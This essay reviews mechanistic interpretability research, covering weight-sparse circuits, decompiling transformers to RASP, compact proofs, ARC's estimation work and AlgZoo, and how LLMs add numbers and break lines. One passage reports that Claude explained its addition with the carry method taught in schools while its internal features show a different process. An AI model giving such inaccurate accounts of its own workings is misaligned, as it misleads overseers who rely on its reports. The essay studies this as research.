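| Double mark | positive | positive | positive | double |
| Single mark | positive | negative | negative | single |

Probes could have found both variables. What the weights add is that one serves as an address and the other as the content.

A second circuit shows why the steps matter in practice. The model has to close a list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested, and one of its activations encodes the nesting depth. A researcher who found that variable might expect the model to count brackets. In fact, an attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. With made-up numbers and a threshold of 0.15, the consequences are easy to work out:

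| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Treated as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | flat |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | nested |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | flat (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | nested (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit, and the model made them. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. This suggests that they do some averaging too, although other methods could also fail on long lists.

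These examples were favourable, since the researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day studying each by hand. The main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections in total, of which the task uses nine, so someone might have found the circuit without knowing the task. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced it unaided. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is more encouraging about the rest of such models, reporting that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models.

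Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues don't expect them to ever match the best models. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

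To learn about ordinary models, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They changed the "which kind" variable in the sparse model from double to single and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. This is evidence that the two models share a variable, but more evidence is needed to show that the dense model computes and uses it in the same way.

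### From a network back to a program

The most literal way to recover an algorithm is to turn the network into code. In 2024 Michaud and colleagues converted small trained recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, into Python programs. An ordinary Python loop is a poor match for transformers, which work differently.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, therefore use a variant of RASP, a programming language with operations modelled on the parts of a transformer. "Select" scores pairs of positions, as attention does, and "aggregate" averages information according to those scores. Other operations work on each position separately, like an MLP. The job of the induction head that completed "Durs" with "ley" takes three lines in a simplified notation:

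```
previous = aggregate(select(key position = query position - 1), token)
match    = select(key previous = query token)
answer   = aggregate(match, token)
```

The second line finds a position whose previous token was "Durs", and the third copies the token at that position. The program applies to text of any length, whereas a circuit diagram usually describes inputs of one length and form.

The conversion first translates the transformer exactly into a program. Every path through the transformer becomes a variable expressed in tokens and positions instead of unlabelled directions. For example, a first-layer head can compare tokens with tokens, tokens with positions, positions with tokens, or positions with positions, so it becomes four "select" operations whose matrices come directly from the weights. The program is correct, but the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, which makes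 it too large to be useful to a reader.

Huang and colleagues then delete everything that makes little difference to the output and try to replace each learned matrix with a standard operation such as "key equals query". They accept a program if, on at least 90% of inputs, it matches the network's predictions at every position that counts.

The method was tested on small transformers trained on algorithmic problems and formal languages. It often produced a short program when a network could handle longer inputs than those in its training, but failed to find one when the network couldn't. Some of the programs confirmed earlier guesses, including copying by induction and counting open brackets. One network found the most common symbol in a list by computing the fraction of positions each symbol occupied and picking the largest.

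Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the second group relies on something more complicated. This fits the idea that a network generalises when it has learned a simple procedure, but the method may also contribute to the result. The translation assumes that a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation, which tends to be true in the networks that generalise. Which programs look short also depends on the library of standard operations. So finding a program that matches the network is good evidence of an algorithm, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that there is none.

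## Proofs and loss estimates as tests of a complete explanation

Huang and colleagues checked their programs by comparing them with the network on many inputs. Someone who knows a network's algorithm should also be able to work out how well the network performs without trying every input, as a programmer can show that a sorting program works on lists it has never been run on.

A researcher can do this by hand for the toy distance network. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then $a - b$ follows a bell curve with variance 2, and the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56. The other neuron has the same average by symmetry, so the average output is about 1.13. Estimating this average by running the network on random inputs would take about 7,000 runs for a typical error of 0.01. The calculation requires knowing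 that the network adds its variables, which a list of the variables would not show.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a test of explanations. Each of their proofs combines a program that computes a number from a network's weights with a theorem guaranteeing that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly how much computation the program does. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof extremely long. Guaranteeing only that the accuracy is at least 0% requires no computation, but is useless. A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee a high accuracy with far less computation than trying every input.

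They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy and used none of the 15 pairwise procedures described earlier. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and copies whatever it attends to. For example, 27 gets about 91% of the attention in the list 23, 27, 25, 22.

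| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| "Cubic" | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| "Sub-cubic" | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof avoids checking most of the roughly 17 million possible lists because the head's output is a weighted average. If the network answers 27 on every list that ends in 22 and otherwise contains only 27 and 23, or only 27 and 25, it must also answer 27 on the list 23, 27, 25, 22. So the proof only has to check combinations of three numbers. The sub-cubic proof uses the whole explanation. For example, it can replace the full table of attention scores with a simple rule in which a number's score depends only on its size. It then assumes the worst case for everything the rule leaves out.

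The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation is only approximately true, and a proof has to assume the worst case for every discrepancy between it and the network. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees for networks whose attention scores followed the simple rule more closely. This is what we would expect if the guarantee measures how faithful the explanation is.

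It also measures how good the researchers are at writing proofs. Without one trick for combining worst cases, the sub-cubic guarantee dropped from 70% to 35% with a proof of about the same length. The obvious way to find a lower limit for a sum is to add the lowest value of each term, but that limit is too low if those values never occur together. The trick reduces this gap. However, the researchers knew where to use it because they knew which parts of the network barely vary.

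Small errors also compound, because several matrices together determine the attention scores. When the researchers approximated each matrix separately, the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Yip and colleagues had similar trouble with modular addition.

### Two explanations of group multiplication

Proofs become more interesting when researchers disagree about the algorithm, as they did about networks that multiply elements of a group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the six ways to rearrange three objects. Multiplying two rearrangements means finding the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. As in the shuffling task, swapping the first two objects and then the last two turns ABC into BCA. Modular addition is also a kind of group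 multiplication, in which the operations are rotations.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reach different conclusions about how networks with one hidden layer learned to multiply the 120 rearrangements of five objects.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Mathematicians call such a translation into matrices a representation. For the two swaps above, it could be

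$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$

where the matrix nearest the equals sign swaps the first two objects and the one to its left swaps the last two. The network then multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate's matrix and adds up the diagonal. With these matrices, the sum (called the trace) counts the positions in which the candidate agrees with the right answer, so BCA gets the highest score, 3. The networks use more economical matrices, but the principle is the same.

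The evidence looked strong. In the most closely studied network, the traces for two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Replacing the relevant part of the hidden layer with the entries of the product matrices even reduced the loss by 70%.

Stander and colleagues saw something else in the hidden layer. In the vast majority of neurons, each input's contribution took almost exactly one value for each coset of some subgroup. In the simplest case, a coset is the set of all rearrangements that put a particular object in a particular position. A version for three objects shows how such a neuron can work. Let $p_A$ be the position to which the first rearrangement moves A, and let $q_3$ be the position from which the second rearrangement takes the object that it puts third. The neuron for "A ends up third" is

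$\mathrm{ReLU}(p_A - q_3)$.

In the example, the first swap moves A to position 2, and the second moves whatever is in position 2 to position 3. The two numbers match, so the neuron is 0, as it always is when A ends up third. If the neuron is positive, A must be somewhere else, and the neuron lowers the score of every candidate that has A third. There are nine of these neurons, one for each object and position. Their total effect can be compared with the traces:

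| Candidate | BCA | BAC | ACB | CBA | ABC | CAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total from the nine neurons | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Both methods choose BCA, and their scores correlate at 0.89, although the nine neurons never multiply matrices. A correlation between a network's scores and the traces is therefore poor evidence that the network multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues proved this more generally. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest representation, where each "matrix" is +1 for an even rearrangement or −1 for an odd one.

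They also tested their explanation by replacing every ReLU with an absolute value. If the explanation is right, all that matters is whether a neuron's input is 0, so this change should not hurt performance. Accuracy stayed perfect, and the loss fell. In the three-object version, the change would double every penalty and leave the right answer at 0.

### How the proofs judged them

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but had not worked out how the neurons combine.

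In the three-object version, a researcher could label all nine neurons correctly and still not know whether the network works, because the labels don't specify how each neuron numbers the positions. Suppose the neuron for "C ends up third" numbers the positions 1, 3, 2 instead of 1, 2, 3 for both of its inputs. It is still 0 whenever C ends up third, so its label is still correct. But in the example it now computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2 - 3) = 0$ instead of $\mathrm{ReLU}(3 - 2) = 1$, so BAC loses its only penalty and ties with the right answer.

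Wu and colleagues argue that the neurons that work together use consistent numbers, which come from a representation that shuffles a small set of vectors. In the three-object version, the vectors stand for the three objects. Their account uses representations to explain which numbers the neurons use and cosets to explain why those numbers cancel. It also explains why networks learn one representation with four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size, a puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The common one shuffles as few as five vectors and needs 25 neurons, one for each pair, while the rarer one needs at least ten vectors and so 100 neurons.

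Consistent numbering also allows a short proof. In the three-object version, every pair of rearrangements produces the same six scores (0, −1, −1, −2, −2 and −2), attached to different candidates, so checking one pair shows that all 36 come out right. With five objects there are 14,400 pairs, but the proof program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and checks it with a single run. It then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer's lead in the ideal network is bigger than that difference, the real network must be right too.

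On 100 trained networks, trying every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and gave the true accuracy, 100%. The proof based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. The guarantee was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. The proof based on cosets alone guaranteed 0% for every network.

Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks really did not fit the explanation. In some, the numbering was inconsistent, and in others some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Among the 55 networks without either problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%. These findings seem to me the best argument for the approach, because all 100 networks had the properties that the earlier teams had reported, and nothing in those reports would have suggested that half of them worked differently.

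Interventions had been less able to distinguish a correct explanation from an incorrect one. The researchers repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and the results still appeared to support it.

A guarantee of 0% does not refute an explanation, though. Wu and colleagues say that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation but that a poor one is not strong evidence against it. Whoever translated the informal coset explanation into a proof may have made the bound looser than necessary.

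### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center supported the research on compact proofs but thinks that provable guarantees will never work for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to rule out every unlucky way in which the parts of a network might interact, and that it is very hard to prove that a pattern is absent. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although mathematicians expect it.

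The center instead wants estimates that treat the parts as unrelated at first and are revised when someone points out a relation. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, an estimate of this kind came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

The center calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from the network's structure rather than from examples of its behaviour. The average output calculated for the toy distance network is an example. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, admits that the center has no clear definition, but gives a rule of thumb of never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

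Researchers can grade such an estimate by comparing it with random sampling. If they run a network on $N$ random inputs and average the results, the expected squared error is proportional to $1/N$. A good mechanistic estimate should be at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. The center conjectures that such an estimate always exists, given suitable advice about the network's structure, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

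The other way is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much of a network's behaviour still looks like coincidence. The center's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits of luck left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106 | 107 |
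| The last gate is an OR, and its two inputs are always opposite | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, the result is as surprising as 256 coin tosses that all land heads. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so noticing the OR gate removes more than half of the surprise. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. Establishing this requires checking 22 further matches between the halves, each of which counts as one bit of surprise, and the result is then certain.

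The center counts a trained network as fully understood when the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that went into training it. By this measure, a lookup table is a good explanation of a network that has memorised its answers, unless there is an explanation with a lower total. The totals depend on the alternatives considered. Counting the OR gate as one bit assumes that it could only have been an AND or an OR, with equal probability, and the center has not found a principled way to choose the alternatives.

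### AlgZoo

In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) applied both measures to very small trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights. Hilton, who had disputed Cammarata's optimism about neurons, thinks researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding small ones.

The networks he describes in detail read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. After each number $x_t$, the network updates its neurons $h$ by

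$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_h h_t + W_x x_t)$,

and after the last number another matrix turns the neurons into a score for each position.

| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | Best estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | much cheaper than sampling |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | roughly as good as sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | none as good as sampling |

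With two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. Hilton describes a handmade network that always gets this right, and its two neurons end with the values $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$, as in the toy distance network. The trained version does nearly the same thing. Its behaviour depends on which of six wedge-shaped regions contains the pair of inputs. The weights guarantee the right answer in four of them, but in the other two the network gives the two inputs slightly unequal weight, by about 1 part in 2,048. This should cause errors on one pair in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The checks behind this calculation use about 40 bits, which Hilton thinks plausibly matches the amount of selection that training applied.

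The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking every one soon becomes impractical. For the network with 32 parameters, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Hilton says they "more-or-less" understand this network but is less sure of it. They understood it well enough to build a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy, so their understanding passes Marr's practical test.

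### Inside the 432-parameter network

The researchers worked out what five of the sixteen neurons compute, and how. Neurons 2 and 4 form a small circuit that hardly depends on the other neurons. At each step, neuron 2 becomes the sum of the two, and neuron 4 becomes the new input minus that sum, or 0 if the result is negative. Together they keep track of the largest number so far. The other three neurons build on them:

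| Latest input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Neuron 7 is the largest number so far minus the latest input. Neuron 6 is the same except that it leaves out the previous input, and neuron 1 leaves out the input before that. In the bottom row, leaving out the 5 makes no difference, but leaving out the 7 lowers the result from 5 to 3. So 7 must be the largest number, and the largest of the others is 3 + 2 = 5, the second largest in the list. (These values are for an idealised version of the circuit, with weights rounded to whole numbers.)

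Hilton's group extended this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate, better than the trained one. They therefore know a good algorithm that uses some of the same variables, but not whether the trained network uses that algorithm. Most of the trained network's other eleven neurons have many more connections, and the group could not match most of its neurons to those in the handmade network. They also haven't accounted for the errors in their approximations, which grow as the neurons get more complicated. Above all, they can't derive the trained network's 95.3% accuracy. Hilton has set the challenge of finding an estimate as good as sampling for this network, which he says would be "a major research breakthrough".

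Soon after the post appeared, one reader found a good formula for four of the neurons, based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest arrived. Another found that the network's final state follows a spiral that encodes position, with a smaller correction for whether the largest number comes before or after the second largest. These findings came largely from watching the network process examples. To turn them into a mechanistic estimate, someone would have to deduce the same patterns from the weights. In the summary of a talk on 31 August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described matching sampling as "surprisingly difficult" for networks of this kind.

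The center has made more progress with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from the averages and covariances of the inputs, adding higher-order statistics when more precision is needed, and calculates how each layer changes them. This is a systematic version of the calculation for the toy distance network. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the paper's best methods beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

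A network with random weights has no learned algorithm to explain, so estimates for such networks don't yet test anyone's understanding. The Alignment Research Center hopes to adapt the methods to follow a network through training. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public contest that also starts with random networks, because good estimates for trained ones are hard to get "even for tiny models".

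### Does a tight bound single out one algorithm?

A bound can at least rule out incomplete explanations that pass other tests. In the network with two routes to its answer, for example, the explanation "$A$ only" predicts every output correctly. But a proof based on it has to allow for the worst possible value of $B$, the other copy of the input. When the input is 0, the proof can't rule out that $B$ is 1, which would make the output wrong, so it guarantees only 50% accuracy. The guarantee is no higher for "$B$ only", and it reaches 100% only if the explanation includes both neurons.

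A tight bound shows little understanding unless the proof is also short, because trying every input gives a perfect bound without explaining how the network works. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends compact proofs partly because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. But two different explanations could lead to equally short and tight proofs. For example, a proof that treats each comparison as one step could give the same guarantee for both formulas for $\max(a,b)$. To distinguish the formulas, researchers would also have to prove something about how the network behaves with a neuron switched off. A bound therefore supports an explanation only at the level of detail of the proof's steps, and only for the behaviour the proof covers.

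### Is the standard too strict?

These tests are too strict for many purposes. The coset explanation scored 0%, although most of what it says about individual neurons is true and the later explanation builds on it. Gao and colleagues used a partial circuit to predict two kinds of mistake in a model that closes brackets, although they could not calculate how often the model is right. The five neurons in Hilton's network count for almost nothing by the sampling standard, yet we know in detail what they compute and how.

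These tests are also hard to apply in practice because they need a mathematical definition of the inputs and of a good answer. Such definitions are easy to write for lists of random numbers, but nobody can write down the distribution of everything people type into a chatbot. Winer lists both problems among those the center still has to solve.

Hilton would presumably answer the charge of strictness by saying that large language models can easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo*. If researchers can't fully explain a 432-parameter network that does one of them, they are a long way from fully explaining a model that does them all. I find this convincing as an argument about full understanding, but it doesn't show that researchers must fully explain small networks before they can partly understand large ones.

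Researchers can also meet the standard without understanding much. The center wants algorithms that produce the estimates automatically, and nobody would need to follow them. Hilton accepts that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this approach.

The strict standard makes most sense for rare failures. If a network fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss the failure, and a partial explanation may leave out the part that fails. In the experiments on random networks, the advantage over sampling grew as the events became rarer.

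## Addition and line breaking in large language models

Each network in *AlgZoo* learns a single task, whereas a large language model learns to add from ordinary text, along with everything else it can do. Nobody can derive the language model's accuracy from its weights, so researchers piece together its procedure from probes, interventions and partial readings of the weights. They have done this in unusual detail for two tasks, adding small numbers and deciding where to break a line of text.

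### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models with six to eight billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

They found that nine variables describe most of what these models use about a number $a$ when adding. One is $a$ itself. The others are $\cos(2\pi a/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi a/T)$ for the periods $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A point that circles while moving steadily forward traces a helix, so they call this a generalised helix. The circles are like those in modular addition, but with periods that suit decimal numbers. If a model could add the angles, it would get this for 36 + 59:

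| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 130° | 212° | 342° | ends in 95 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the largest circle, so the smaller circles help separate them. The straight part of the helix distinguishes 95 from 195.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activations at that number with the fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.21. Using the model's own activations for the right number raised it by 8.34, and using a standard nine-dimensional summary of those activations raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than that summary on some other tasks, including multiplying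 by 1.5, so the models probably encode more about numbers than the helix captures.

They propose that GPT-J uses a procedure called Clock. Attention heads copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for $a+b$, and later MLPs turn this helix into scores for the possible answers. With only 1% of its neurons working normally, GPT-J could still complete 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs to those neurons with sums of waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ preserved about three-quarters of their performance.

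This is good evidence for the variables before and after the addition, but not for how the models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark expected to find the products of cosines that Clock requires, but acknowledge that they couldn't isolate them. They still regard the helix for $a+b$ as compelling evidence for Clock in all three models. But Pizza also produces the cosine and sine of $a+b$, so we can't tell from these which procedure a model uses. The helix for $a+b$ also had less influence in Llama, the most accurate of the three models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama has a different kind of MLP, and they allow that Clock may be only one of several methods working together.

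### Thousands of small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already come to a very different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama3 models. They examined individual neurons on all four arithmetic operations and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

One example is 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, a neuron in layer 24 becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron slightly raises the score of the right answer, 158, and together they raise it enough for the model to produce that answer.

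The researchers first found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over the four operations. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 3,200 for each operation, were enough. A program then compared each neuron with a list of rules and counted a match if the overlap was above 0.6. It matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule.

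If the rules are right, switching off the neurons for one rule should mainly hurt the problems to which it applies. It did, but accuracy on those problems fell by an average of only 29 percentage points from about 95%. The researchers explain that several rules support each answer and that some neurons miss cases their rule should cover. Switching off neurons chosen by all the rules that apply to a given problem reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

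The account is weaker at explaining mistakes. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, so the failures don't seem to come from too few rules applying. The combined push towards the correct answer was slightly smaller on the failures, which fits the theory, but the difference is too small to predict failures with much confidence. Nikankin and colleagues also point out that people wrote the list of rules, so it may not match the divisions the model uses.

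### How far the two accounts conflict

Since both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, we can't put the disagreement down to different models. Part of it is a matter of grain. Consider a neuron that reads the circle with period 10 and computes

$\cos\big(2\pi(a+b-5)/10\big)$.

This value is 1 when the sum ends in 5 and at most 0.81 otherwise. If the neuron is active only when the value is above 0.9, it follows the rule "the sum ends in 5" exactly. Nikankin and colleagues would list this rule as a heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would count the neuron among those that read the helix for $a+b$.

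The two accounts disagree about whether the neurons are stages of one calculation. Nikankin and colleagues think that waves are only part of a more complex mechanism, which is consistent with the fitted waves failing to reproduce a quarter of the performance. But a list of rules is also incomplete. A neuron can detect sums ending in 5 only if an earlier part of the model has combined the last digits of the two numbers, and labelling the neuron doesn't explain how that happens.

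### Tracing 36 + 59 through Claude

Ameisen and colleagues have the best account of that step, though in another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others on one prompt. To make one, they first train a replacement for the model's MLP layers, which approximates their outputs using a dictionary of features like a sparse autoencoder's. For the chosen prompt, they then add error terms to make up the difference from the real model, and fix the attention shares at their real values. Each feature's input is now a plain sum of contributions, and earlier feature $s$ contributes

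$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$

to later feature $t$, where $a_s$ is its activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of all the direct routes between them. The researchers drop the weakest links and group similar features by hand.

For 36 + 59, the graph has parallel paths, which look roughly like this:

| Path | Combination | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | a number near 36 plus one near 60 | the sum is near 92 |
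| Last digit | a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 | the sum ends in 5 |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle column "lookup table" features because they work like entries in a memorised addition table.

They also have a neat argument for why the model needs this step. Suppose a feature adds a contribution $f(x)$ from one number to a contribution $g(y)$ from the other, and is active when the total is positive. Whatever $f$ and $g$ are,

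$[f(1)+g(4)] + [f(2)+g(3)] = [f(1)+g(3)] + [f(2)+g(4)]$.

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right must be positive. The feature is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. This means no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. A feature can detect one pair, such as a 6 and a 9, and a later feature can combine all the pairs that give the same last digit.

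The researchers tested the graph by reversing the activations of groups of features in Claude. Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the rough size mostly intact. Claude then confidently answered 98, as though both numbers ended in 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Claude answered 91. So the graph correctly separates the two paths but does not fully predict what an intervention will do.

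A graph of one sum doesn't show how the model adds in general, so Ameisen and colleagues also studied the weights between features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 two-digit sums. Most of these links made sense. For example, features for numbers ending in 5 receive input from the features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". This analysis comes closer to describing a general procedure than any single graph could, but it covers only direct links within one position and leaves out links that pass through attention.

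Ameisen and colleagues think their results broadly agree with those of Nikankin and colleagues, but they also show how the rules build on one another to form a "graph of heuristics". They regard the helix as a complementary description. However, waves don't describe some of the important features Ameisen and colleagues found well, such as one for numbers that start with 95.

The researchers' first labels for the features were often wrong. From examples of text, they thought the "6 + 9" feature detected any sum ending in 5, because a 5 tended to come next. They noticed the mistake only when they plotted the feature's activation over every pair of numbers. Such a complete plot isn't possible for a feature about refusing requests, for example.

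### Claude's own explanation

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude how it had reached 95. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph for this conversation contained the same features as before. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process that gives it no insight into its own method.

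The same features also do arithmetic in text that doesn't pose an arithmetic problem. The "6 + 9" feature was active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, so the correct year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the "9 + 9" feature, Claude predicted 1998 instead. It is still unclear how Claude detects that a citation calls for addition.

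### Errors and frozen attention

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. One reason the rest fall short is that the graphs contain error terms, which feed into other features but are themselves unexplained. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and still left a normalised error of 21.7%. When a user scrambled the letters of a request for malware, the graph at the scrambled words was almost all error, so nobody could trace why Claude refused. Tracing circuits through the model's own neurons, as Arora and colleagues do, avoids these error terms.

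The replacement may produce the right activations in a different way from the model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Frozen attention can hide the whole procedure. Asked when the Second World War ended and given three options, Claude chose B, 1945. The graph attributed this to the letter B in the question, which is true but doesn't explain why Claude attended to that option. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by splitting up the attention scores. Before scaling, a head's score for two positions is $x^\top W x'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are their residual streams and $W$ combines two of the head's weight matrices.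 If features $u_i$ and $u'_j$ make up the two streams, with activations $a_i$ and $a'_j$, then

$x^\top W x' = \sum_{i,j} a_i a'_j\,(u_i^\top W u'_j)$,

plus terms for errors and constants. Researchers can therefore look for the pairs of features that raised the score most. Here, the relevant heads matched signs that a multiple-choice answer was due with features that marked an option as correct. Moving the "correct answer" features to another option changed Claude's choice.

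The method still doesn't automatically show why a head didn't attend to the other positions, although all positions compete for its attention. It also uses sparse autoencoders at every layer in place of the replacement MLPs, so the links through the real MLPs are no longer linear.

Other researchers still leave attention out of their analyses. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, treats attention as constant and calls explaining it "a separate, harder problem". Bushnaq and colleagues can split a head's attention scores into contributions from pairs of weight pieces instead of pairs of features, but so far only in their small model. Changing the model may also help. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-2 with sparser attention needed about a sixteenth as many pairs of positions to account for 90% of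 the influence in its graphs.

### Knowing when a line is full

Attention performs most of the computation in the second task, line breaking. Computer code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model that continues such a text has to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, lines can hold 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum.", needs ten characters including the space, so Claude should start a new line. Its input consists of tokens, without character counts or a mark for the edge of the page.

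Claude therefore needs to know how many characters are in the current line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages followed a twisting curve, with six dimensions needed to capture 95% of its variance. Ten features cover overlapping stretches of the curve, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65. A linear probe also predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but this accuracy does not show that the model stores the count along a single direction.

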